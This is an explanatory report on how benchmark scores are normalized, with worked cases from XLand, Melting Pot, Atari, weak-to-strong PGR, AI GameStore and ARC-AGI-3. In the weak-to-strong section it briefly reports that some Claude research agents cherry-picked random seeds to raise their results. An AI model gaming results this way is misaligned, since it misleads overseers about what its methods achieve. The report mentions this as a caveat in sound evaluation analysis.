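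An agent's score can therefore fall even though the agent hasn't changed. Suppose agents A and B from the start of this section play two XLand games, where the best known returns are 100 and 400. B has the higher mean score, 0.525 to 0.425. If a later agent then earns 1,000 in the second game, B's mean falls to 0.30 and A's to 0.35, so A now ranks above B.

The XLand evaluation avoids part of this problem by comparing agents by percentiles instead of means. It sorts each agent's normalized scores from worst to best and compares the lower half, up to the median. One agent counts as better only if it is at least as good at every percentile in that half and strictly better at one or more. By this rule, B is better than A under the old references. Under the new ones, neither is better, because B has the higher worst score but A has the higher median. Changing the references still changes the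 result here, but it removes the ranking instead of reversing it. However, this rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

A moving reference is useful for training. With a fixed reference, agents could reach a score of 1 while better play was still possible, and the score would not show what they had left to learn. The designers used the moving reference to guide training over five generations of agents, but reported results on separate test games with a fixed set of other players so that the generations could be compared. The final agent's median score on those games was 112%, so it beat the estimated best possible score on at least half of them.

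## What goes wrong when the lower reference or the range is badly placed?

A lower reference far below what any sensible agent would score makes every agent look good. A reference range close to zero turns small differences and measurement errors into huge ones. If the upper reference is below the lower reference, the range is negative and better agents get lower scores. Only the negative range changes the order of agents within a task, but the other two faults can badly mislead readers about how good the agents are.

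### A random agent that did too badly

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a DeepMind test suite that measures how well agents deal with strangers. The suite has more than 50 simulated worlds and over 250 test scenarios. Agents first train together in a world, and a scenario then places them in the same world among bots they have never met. The raw score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots.

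The suite has two kinds of reference agent. A random agent picks its actions with equal probability and ignores what it sees. "Exploiters" train directly on the test scenario, for their own reward and for as many steps as the agents under test, so they should be hard to beat. The suite's performance score is a min-max score over all agents, including the random agent and the exploiter, so the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. In most scenarios the random agent is the worst and the exploiter is the best, so a score of 0 usually means random play and 1 usually means an exploiter's level.

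This went wrong in a world called Coins, where two players each have a colour and collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both players do well if they keep to their own colours, and end up near 0 if they grab everything. The random agent scored far below 0, presumably because it collected few coins while its partner took many of the random agent's colour. Every trained agent therefore got a high performance score by comparison. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

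Suppose the random agent earns −200, three trained agents earn −20, 0 and 20, and cooperation would earn 100. The last three columns use different references.

| Agent | Return | Worst agent to best agent | Random play to cooperation | Selfish play to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −200 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A | −20 | 0.82 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

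Raising the upper reference to the cooperative return helps only a little. Agent B does no better than two selfish players who grab everything, but it still scores 0.67 because avoiding the random agent's losses covers two thirds of the range. With selfish play as the lower reference, it is obvious from the scores that none of the agents has learned much.

Coins is a case of an inflated level, not a wrong order. C is ahead of B and B is ahead of A in every column, so someone who only had to pick the best of the three could use any of them. (The wide range also reduces the task's weight in an average, as with any range.)

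The random agent can also do too well. In one scenario of Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare food in a shared kitchen, it beat every other agent. The bots in that scenario were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. The random agent therefore got a performance score of 1, and the worst of the other agents got 0. In two scenarios of a world called Territory, the random agent beat some of the trained agents but lost to most. A reader who takes 0 to mean random play would misread the scores in all three.

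### Exploiters that failed to learn

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent:

| World | Scenario numbers |
|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight | 2 in each |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 |
| Paintball: King of the Hill | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 |
| Running with Scissors in the Matrix: Repeated | 0 to 4 |
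| Territory: Inside Out | 1 |

Their explanation is that the bots can make a task too hard for a beginner. In a paintball match, for instance, skilled opponents might eliminate a new player before it earns any reward to learn from. The cause may be different in Clean Up, where players have to clean up pollution for everyone's benefit. Only agents trained to maximize the group's average return did significantly better than random, and the exploiters trained for their own return.

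When the exploiter fails, the best of the tested agents becomes the upper reference, however weak it is. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both earn 10 points and the best tested agent earns 12. That agent scores 1, although it is barely better than random. If a stronger exploiter earns 50, the agent's score drops to 0.05. Agapiou and colleagues found a stronger exploiter for Running with Scissors by training it with a different algorithm. For the other scenarios, they warn that the scores look artificially high. They also plotted the raw returns in every scenario, so readers can check how far each agent got above random play.

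### A minimum that no agent comes near

Evaluators can avoid depending on a random agent by using the lowest and highest possible scores as references. Jordan and colleagues show why this makes tasks hard to compare. In their example, scores on one task run from −100 to 10 and random play earns about 0. On a second task, scores run from 10 to 1,000 and random play earns about 20. Random play then gets

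(0 + 100) / (10 + 100) = 0.91 on the first task

(20 − 10) / (1,000 − 10) = 0.01 on the second

On the first task, everything between random and perfect play fits into the top 0.09 of the scale. An agent that earns 5 points, halfway from random to perfect, gets 0.95, but it would get 0.5 if random play were the lower reference. On the second task, most agents will score near 0, even if they have learned a lot more than the agents on the first. Someone who saw only the normalized scores would conclude that the first task was nearly solved and that agents had made almost no progress on the second.

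The lowest possible score has advantages as a lower reference because it doesn't depend on a recruited player or a training run, and no agent can fall below it. It is also the right choice when very low scores are a real danger, since reliably avoiding −100 is then an achievement. It misleads when an agent would have to fail deliberately to score that badly.

### Dividing by almost nothing

In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, random play averages 0.0 points when rounded to one decimal place. Bellemare and colleagues divided by the unrounded average and got scores in the thousands.

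Suppose that the random agent gets across once in 100 games, for an average of 0.01. The best learning method, RAM, earned 19.1 points, so its normalized score is 1,910. If the random agent gets across twice instead, by luck, every method's normalized score halves, even though the random agent isn't under test. RAM's score falls to 955.

The five learning methods did poorly in Freeway despite these enormous normalized scores. An agent that held one joystick action for the whole game earned 21 points, more than any of them. In Asteroids, random play earned 1,527 points and RAM earned 907, for a normalized score of 0.59. RAM's mean over the two games is about 955 if we use the first estimate for Freeway, and its Asteroids result has almost no effect on that mean.

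Subtracting a lower reference does not prevent this if the range is still tiny. In Zaxxon, the best of the 37 simple baseline agents scored 2 points and the worst scored 0. LSH scored 3,365, so its baseline-normalized score is almost 1,700, which adds about 31 to its mean over 55 games. Bellemare and colleagues note that Zaxxon alone made LSH look dramatically better than the other methods on this mean. In game-by-game tests, BASS was significantly better than LSH in 36 games and significantly worse in 17.

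### An upper reference below random play

Suppose that random play earns 0 points, the upper reference earns −10 and an agent earns −5. The agent's normalized score is (−5 − 0) / (−10 − 0) = 0.5. The upper reference scores 1 by definition, so the agent appears to be half as good as the upper reference even though it earned more points. An agent that did worse than both, earning −20, would score 2.

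Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, had to deal with this when they compared training algorithms on 62 Atari games. Their upper reference was TRPO, an older algorithm, which can do worse than random play. If both the agent and TRPO are below random, they turn the fraction upside down:

(TRPO − random) / (agent − random)

The table uses the same references as above, with TRPO at −10.

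| Agent's return | Usual formula | Formula of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −10 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The correction restores the order among agents that do worse than random. But their scores grow without limit as they approach random play, then turn negative when they do slightly better than random. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is still wrong when an agent beats random play and TRPO does not, but report that this never happened in their Atari results. Dividing the agent's lead over TRPO by the absolute value of the range would instead give the five agents scores of −1, 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, which puts them all in the right order.

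Melting Pot avoids negative ranges by always using the best agent as the upper reference. If it had always set the random agent to 0 and the exploiter to 1, the scale would have been inverted in the cooking scenario that the random agent won.

### Small ranges in weak-to-strong training

Even a range with the right sign and sensible references can be too small to measure with. This is a recurring problem for performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps:

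1. Train a weak model on correct answers and measure its performance.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measure its performance.
3. Train the same strong model on correct answers. Its performance is called the strong ceiling.

PGR = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong ceiling − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not hurt the strong model's performance. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term rewarding confident predictions to the training objective.

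Suppose now that the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, the strong model with weak supervision gets 61.5%, and the ceiling is 62%. PGR is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the strong model's measured accuracy is off by one point in either direction, PGR could be anywhere from 0.25, a weak result, to 1.25, which is better than training on correct answers. Errors of this size are normal, since an accuracy near 60% on a 1,000-question test has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.5 points. An error of 1.5 points changes PGR by about 0.8 here, but by only 0.08 if the ceiling is 80%.

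The reference accuracies are also measured with error. If the weak model's true accuracy is 61%, the same result of 61.5% gives a PGR of 0.5. The errors partly cancel if all three models answer the same questions, since an easy set of questions raises all three accuracies.

Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the formula unchanged. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) includes an experiment with DeepSeek-Math in which the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a range of 8.2 points. Ordinary training on the weak model's answers reached 16.8%, a reported PGR of 65.85%. The best of 20 variants of a new method reached 21.8%, a PGR of 126.83%.

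All the accuracies in this experiment are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test with 500 questions. If so, one question is worth 2.4 percentage points of PGR, so the two decimal places are meaningless. The best variant would then have beaten the ceiling by 11 questions, which could easily be luck, especially for the best of 20 attempts. It could also be a real improvement, because the "ceiling" is another trained model, which a better method can exceed.

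One way researchers have tried to avoid the problem is to drop tasks with small gaps. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) averages PGR only over tasks where the strong model beats the weak one by at least four standard errors. The standard error of the range is then at most a quarter of the range, so the denominator can't be mostly noise. However, the average no longer covers tasks on which the two models are close.

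Another option is to choose models that are far apart in performance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study of whether AI agents can do alignment research. They picked a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion, partly because their performance differed substantially. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours. With a wide range, chance errors are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Luck in the search itself could still have affected the result, since some agents cherry-picked random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run). A smaller range would have magnified any gain from this.

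A method with a high PGR on one pair of models also may not work on another pair. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They reported this in points, which was safer than reporting a PGR. If the gap had been only one point, the same improvement would have given a PGR of 0.5 and looked like a success.

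Some researchers avoid relying on PGR alone. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines it but reports test accuracy instead, to give a more detailed picture. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a ratio that does not involve the ceiling. It divides the error of a strong model trained on a small set of correct answers by the error of the strong model trained on weak answers, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum. A ratio above 1 means that weak supervision was the better choice. The ratio avoids dividing by a small difference between two models, and it can help anyone who has a few correct answers decide how to use them. However, it becomes unstable if the model trained on weak answers makes almost no avoidable errors.

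The upper reference can also be a perfect score. In a follow-up study by Anthropic, Claude agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic measured the "percentage of safety gap closed", where 0% is the untreated model and 100% is a perfect score on the benchmarks. This avoids the noise of a second trained model, and no result can exceed 100%. But the range is still tiny if the untreated model is close to perfect, and a perfect score may be out of reach. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. With the released model as the upper reference, Sonnet 5's result would have been about 90%.

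## How does the choice of human reference change the verdict?

Whether an agent counts as superhuman can depend on which human it is compared with. Rainbow, an Atari agent from 2017, has a median human-normalized score of about 2, so in a typical game it beat random play by about twice as many points as the human reference did. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, kept Rainbow's published scores but used human world records as the upper reference, which lowered the median to 0.042.

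### One tester and 49 games

The standard human scores for Atari began with one professional games tester, whom Mnih and colleagues had play the 49 games on which they tested DQN. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for up to five minutes each time. The average score for each game became the reference. Like DQN, the tester played without sound.

Mnih and colleagues counted DQN as "human-level" in a game if its normalized score was at least 0.75, which it reached in 29 of the 49 games. The label therefore covered some games in which the tester was clearly better.

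Bellemare and colleagues raise two objections to human references. People who don't play for points make the reference too low, while people's prior knowledge makes it high for a beginner. Without being told, a person expects to climb a ladder and avoid a skull. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, but collecting it lets the player fly for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that general-purpose agents don't learn to collect the fuel and soon die.

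Later researchers extended the list to 57 games, and some of the numbers changed. Toromanoff and colleagues credit their human scores to Mnih and colleagues but list 30.5 points for Breakout, where the original has 31.8. They also call this reference a "beginner" baseline. The player could reasonably be called either a professional or a beginner, since they played games for a living but had only two hours with each game.

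### Agent57 beats the human reference in every game

As scores rose, many researchers took a human-normalized score above 1 to mean superhuman play. R2D2 (2018) and MuZero (2019) exceeded 1 in 52 and 51 of the 57 games, respectively. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to exceed 1 in all 57.

Among the last few games, Montezuma's Revenge was hard because an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it sees any reward. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, so it struggles to work out which mistakes lowered it. Agent57 trains 32 policies, ranging from very exploratory to purely points-seeking, and learns which to use in each game.

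Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but took 78 billion for Skiing. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculates that 100 billion frames is 52.7 years of continuous play. At that rate, 78 billion frames is about 41 years, while the human tester had two hours of practice. A human-normalized score doesn't account for this difference, so Fan suggests also dividing scores by the number of training frames.

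Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe their result as beating "the standard human benchmark". They treat that benchmark as a mark of reasonable performance and concede that it may underestimate what people can do. Fan reads the result as a claim of superhuman performance and rejects that claim because the benchmark may underestimate human ability.

### World records as the upper reference

Toromanoff and colleagues found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game scores. They calculated record-normalized scores, with random play at 0 and the record at 1.

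The table shows the three games where the record is the largest multiple of the usual human score, and two where the record and the usual human score are close. The last column gives the usual human score on the record scale.

| Game | Random | Usual human reference | Record | Human reference, record-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.00002 |
| Demon Attack | 162 | 1,971 | 1,556,345 | 0.001 |
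| Phoenix | 757 | 7,243 | 4,014,440 | 0.002 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 38 | 0.78 |
| Skiing | −16,268 | −4,337 | −3,272 | 0.92 |

The Video Pinball record is about 5,000 times the usual human reference score. That reference is less than 2,000 points above random play, so the record's human-normalized score is about 46,000. Across all games with both a record and a human reference, the records have a median human-normalized score of 44 and a mean of 993. Video Pinball accounts for about 85% of that mean.

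Toromanoff and colleagues then tested Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, under stricter conditions than usual. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so that memorizing a sequence of moves would not work. They also removed the time limit, because people had set the records over several hours of play. The results depend noticeably on that limit:

| Time allowed per game | Median share of record | Mean share of record | Records beaten, of 58 |
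|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN was still collecting points after 100 hours. Its scores were effectively infinite, so Toromanoff and colleagues counted each as 200% of the record. Those three scores account for about a third of the 30.89% mean.

They conclude that general-purpose agents are far from the best human players, and the median of 3.13% supports that. But it is weak evidence that Rainbow-IQN plays badly by ordinary standards, because the usual human reference has a median of only about 2.3% of the record, by the scores in their table. They class scores below 1% as "failing", and the human reference is below 1% in 20 of 54 games.

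### Later agents against the records

By 2021, some agents had a mean above 100% on the record scale. Fan reports means of 125.92% for Agent57 and 154.27% for GDI-H³, which Fan helped develop. Yet at least 35 of the 57 records still stood. A few very large wins can raise the mean on this scale, as they can on the scale based on the tester's scores.

The table takes Agent57's scores from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) and normalizes them with the references that Toromanoff and colleagues list.

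| Game | Agent57's points | Usual human reference = 1 | World record = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 252,890 | 37 | 1.00 |
| Assault | 49,198 | 107 | 5.8 |
| Atlantis | 1,508,120 | 217 | 0.14 |
| Berzerk | 31,565 | 13 | 0.03 |
| Bowling | 240 | 1.6 | 0.78 |

Of the five games, Atlantis is Agent57's best result by the usual human reference but its second worst by the human record. Bowling is its worst by the usual reference, even though it scores most of the 300 points in a perfect game.

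The low figure for Atlantis is mostly due to the time limit. Researchers usually stop each game after 30 minutes, and Fan lists Agent57 among the agents tested this way. A good agent never dies in Atlantis, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. At its current pace, Agent57 would pass the record after about three and a half hours of play. Fan defends the 30-minute limit because it rewards agents that score quickly, and because some games, such as Kangaroo, let an agent loop forever. Those are good reasons to use the limit when comparing agents with each other, but when comparing agents with people, the human score should also come from 30 minutes of play.

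*Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduces a later agent, MEME, and reports its results after 1 billion frames, compared with 90 billion for Agent57. Both agents beat the usual human reference in all of the first twelve games of the alphabet, from Alien to Boxing, but Agent57 beats the human world record in only three of them and MEME in two. One of MEME's two is Bank Heist, where it averaged 87,793 points against a record of 82,058. The standard deviation was 104,612, so a typical run may well have fallen short of the record.

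### Ordinary players and record holders

An ordinary player is the better reference for judging whether an agent is competent. Few jobs require a world champion, and an evaluator can give ordinary players the same time limit and information as the agent. The Atari tester is only a rough substitute, since one professional is not a sample of ordinary people.

The case for records is strongest when the claim is that an agent is superhuman. AlphaGo earned that description in Go by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A win against someone with two hours of practice would not have supported the claim. Record holders are also certainly playing for points, which answers one of Bellemare and colleagues' objections. Records also leave room to measure progress. With the usual human reference, Agent57's capped score is already 1 in every game, so no later agent can improve on it.

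A human record is the best single game anyone has reported, while an agent's score is an average over many games. Even the record holder would probably average much less. Records also depend on how many people tried. Agent57 scored nearly six times the record in Assault, which could mean that it plays very well or that few skilled people competed.

Neither reference estimates the optimum. An ordinary player usually scores below it, and a record can be above or below it. The robot with two doors shows how a record can be too high. Always going right is the best policy and earns 20 points on average, but about one day in a thousand the right door gives points on all ten trips, for a total of 40. If 5,000 people each played for a day, somebody would almost certainly set a record of 40. With the coin toss (15 points) as the lower reference, the best possible policy would then have a record-normalized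 score of (20 − 15) / (40 − 15) = 0.2.

In Skiing, the record may be the best possible score. Toromanoff and colleagues list a record of −3,272, which they extrapolated from the reported one, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the same number as the optimal score. If so, a normalized score of 1 leaves no room for improvement in Skiing, whereas in Assault it leaves room for at least a sixfold improvement.

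### The median player in AI GameStore

Recent benchmarks for language models tend to use ordinary people who are new to the task as the human reference. ARC-AGI-3 does this. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) do the same with 100 short games based on popular titles from the Apple App Store and Steam. A language model wrote the code for each game from a description of the original, and a person then played it and asked for corrections. Ten of the games are public, and the rest are private so that developers can't train on them.

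The human scores come from 106 people recruited online. Each played ten randomly chosen games once, for two minutes per game, so about ten or eleven people played each game. Models get the same two minutes of game time, but the game pauses after every second while the model decides what to do, so most models took more than ten times as long as the people.

For each game, Ying and colleagues calculate

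score = 100 × (model's points / median human points)

Scores below 1 are raised to 1, scores above 10,000 are cut to 10,000, and the final score is the geometric mean over all games. The formula does not subtract a random agent's score, so 0 corresponds to 0 points. If pressing keys at random earns points in some game, the model gets credit for them.

With a geometric mean, a different human reference would not change the order of the models (except where the limits apply), but it could change whether a model scores above or below human level. If the evaluators had used players who score twice the median in every game, every model's score would halve.

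In the first results, GPT-5.2 had the highest score of seven models, at about 8. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant. In 30 to 40% of games, most models scored below 1% of the human median. In the others, they typically scored between 10% and 30% of it. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because scores were similar in games that need little precise timing. Games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules were especially hard.

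The floor of 1 has a large effect on these results. Suppose a model earns nothing in 35 games and scores 25 in the other 65. Its geometric mean is 8.1, while its arithmetic mean would be about 16. With a floor of 0.1, the geometric mean would be 3.6, and with no floor it would be 0. The claim that models reached 8% of human level therefore depends partly on how the evaluators count complete failure.

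Scores have since risen well above 100, at least on the ten public games. When Ying and colleagues tested the original seven models on those games, the best score was 8.99. Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Claude Code, later reached 12.46. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) then gave GPT-5.6 Sol a program that stores every image the game has shown and lets the model revisit any of them or enlarge a detail. The model scored 119.99, 148.58 and 140.06 in three runs.

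So on this measure GPT-5.6 Sol now beats the median newcomer, though not necessarily in most of the games. An agent that scored 80 in nine games and reached the limit of 10,000 in the tenth would have a geometric mean of 130, despite losing to the median player in nine of the ten games. With only ten games, one result can also change the overall score a lot. A roughly eightfold improvement in a single game would produce the gap between the lowest and highest of the three runs. Han and colleagues also caution that the model came out after the public games did, so its training data may have included them.

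The reference is also a low bar by design, since the people had two minutes with each game and no second session. *VISTA* includes results on GameWorld, another set of browser games, whose designers recorded one player who was new to the games and one who had studied the rules and practised the controls. Han and colleagues chose the novice as their reference, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the novice.

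## How did ARC-AGI-3's human-relative scoring shape its results?

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule lowered the scores of slow agents and set 100% well above average human play. It did not create the huge gap between people and AI models at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. It also had little effect on the near-perfect scores that followed in September, which depended far more on how much of a game the test software let a model retain.

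The benchmark consists of 135 puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting, then apply them in levels that get harder. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Twenty-five games are public, 55 "semi-private" games are for testing commercial models, and 55 stay secret for a competition.

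### From action counts to a score

The designers wanted to measure how efficiently a player learns, so they count the actions it needs to finish each level of a game it has never seen. They call the score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Reasoning and tool calls are free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. Let h be the human baseline for a level, in actions, and a the agent's number of actions:

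1. Divide h by a. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.5.
2. Square the result, which turns 0.5 into 0.25.
3. Cut off anything above 1.15. An unfinished level gets 0.
4. Take a weighted average over the game's levels, using the level number as the weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15.
5. Limit the game's score to the weighted share of levels the agent finished. An agent that finishes four levels of five can get at most 10/15, or 67%.
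6. Average over all games.

Step 1 is a normalized score. If the raw score is 1/a, the lower reference is 0 (never finishing) and the upper reference is 1/h, the usual formula gives (1/a) / (1/h) = h/a. Step 2 cannot be written this way, because no choice of references could reproduce a square.

The formula in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), instead caps h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 1.32, although the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. Han and colleagues, who used the official scorer in their VISTA experiments, report that it squares first and then applies the cap. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another agent for these games, describes the same order. With this order, an agent gets the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

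The placement matters for an agent that is fast on some levels and slow on others. If it gets the maximum score on the first four of five levels, it can take up to 19% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the technical report's formula, it could take up to 67% more.

### How the square can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Agent B matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth.

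| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| RHAE | 25% | 40% |
| Without the square | 50% | 40% |
| Without the level weights | 25% | 60% |
| Without either | 50% | 60% |
| Share of levels finished | 100% | 60% |

RHAE ranks B first, but without the square, A would lead by 50% to 40%. The level weights partly offset the square by favouring A, which got further. With both the square and the weights applied, A would have to cut its actions to at most 1.58 times the baseline to match B.

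The designers squared the score because they thought a linear score gives too much credit for inefficient play, since an agent that took twice as many actions as a human would still get half marks. They wanted a larger gap between nearly human and clearly worse performance. They also wanted to penalize agents that try actions until something works. This had been a problem in a 2025 preview competition, where the top two entries both searched as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a solution. The winner's score of 12.58% is not comparable with later scores, because ARC Prize (2026) only added the square and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026.

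The scoring weights levels because the first level of each game is a tutorial, which an agent can sometimes finish by luck. The cap prevents an extreme result from dominating the average, such as an exploit that takes two actions where people need 20. The limit in step 5 stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on easy ones.

These are sensible aims, but squaring works against one of them. The designers say that later levels require a fuller understanding of the game. Agent A has shown that it understands all five levels, yet it earns only 15 of a possible 60 points for finishing the last two. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar system at all would rank A first. B's lead is defensible only if wasted actions are harmful, as they would be for a robot that can break things.

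Real results show the same pattern. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that an agent from the company Symbolica, built on Claude Opus 4.6, finished 113 of 182 levels (62%) but scored 36.08%. The gap between the two percentages comes from slow play and from the heavier weights on the levels it missed.

The square may also have influenced how people build agents. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 competition, derives its design from the scoring formula, including the square and the level weights. Because thinking costs nothing in RHAE, an agent should think for as long as it can before each move. (In the competition it can't think for very long, since all its games have to run on one GPU within nine hours.)

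### Who counts as 100%

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people finished.

The baseline for a level is now the median action count among the players who finished that level. If an even number finished, it is the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of players who finished each public game. In bp35, 14 people played and two finished. The baseline for its last level, which carries a fifth of the game's weight, is therefore the higher of those two players' counts, and the other 12 players don't affect it. In sp80, two of 12 players finished the last level and three finished the one before. Those two levels make up 52% of the game's weight.

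Players who complete a level that most others fail are probably better than average, which makes the baseline demanding. A baseline from two people is also noisy, and squaring amplifies the noise. If the baseline is 20% too high, every score below the cap on that level rises by up to 44%.

People who gave up have no action count for the level, which is a practical reason to leave them out of the baseline. ARC Prize describes the baseline as typical *proficient* play, and it is reasonable as a target, but it isn't what an average person achieves. Across the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is correct in the sense that at least two people solved each one, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people score 100%.

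OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%, not 100%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, as its own models were doing badly, but an outside critic, momom2, arrived at a similar one. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 reads a range of 40% to 80% off the technical report's graphs. The post calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the designers chose a metric that guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them. That is too harsh, since every step of the formula is public, but the complaint about the contrast is fair, because it compares the best few players in each game with an average over everything a model did.

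### The revision of April 2026

At launch, ARC-AGI-3 used a stricter baseline, the second-best human player on each level, and capped each level's score at 100%. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards, so a very tight baseline could give a player a low score because of bad luck. Under the old cap, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the faster levels couldn't make up for the slow one.

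Changing the baseline can greatly affect an agent's score on a single level. Suppose five players finish a level in 20, 25, 35, 50 and 80 actions. Moving the baseline from the second-best player (25 actions) to the median player (35 actions) raises the score of an agent that needs 50 actions from 25% to 49%. On the hardest levels, however, the baseline stayed the same, because when only two or three people finish a level, the median player under ARC Prize's rule is the second-best player. This was the case for the last level of five of the 25 public games.

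ARC Prize put the net effect of the revision at 0.5 percentage points, for people and AI alike, and called it marginal. Half a point is indeed marginal for a person who scores 48%. But it equals the highest score of any model in the technical report of 20 April:

| Model | Launch score cited in *Workspace Optimization* | Technical report of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
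| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 went from third place to first, but the revised scoring can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4's score fell, and a more lenient baseline and a higher cap can't lower the score for the same moves in the same games. Something else must have changed too, such as the games or the runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several public games on the day of the revision.

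The order of these four models means very little. In a game with six levels, finishing the tutorial at human pace is worth 1/21 of the game's score. At that rate, a model would score about 0.50% over 55 games by finishing six tutorials and nothing else.

### Did the formula cause the low launch scores?

The square could have lowered the launch scores by at most a factor of five, because ARC Prize, to save money, stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Every level that a model finished therefore scored at least (1/5)², or 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, so it could have scored at most 2.5% without the square, and at most 12.5% if the score had ignored action counts and only credited finished levels.

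The metric exaggerated the gap between the models and people, but the models were far behind at launch under any of these formulas, even if we set the average person's score at 48% instead of 100%.

The technical report argues that the cut-off at five times the baseline has a negligible effect, because a level finished so slowly earns almost nothing. That was probably true of the launch models. But a model stopped on one level also can't play the later ones, which it might have played well. When Han and colleagues relaxed both the cut-off and a time limit, the score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 47.3% to 51.7%.

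### What the model is allowed to remember

A language model can't play a game on its own. It needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and decides what it can look back at. Changing the harness has moved scores much more than any plausible change to the formula would have:

| Model | Games | Simpler harness | Richer harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A variant of one game, TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
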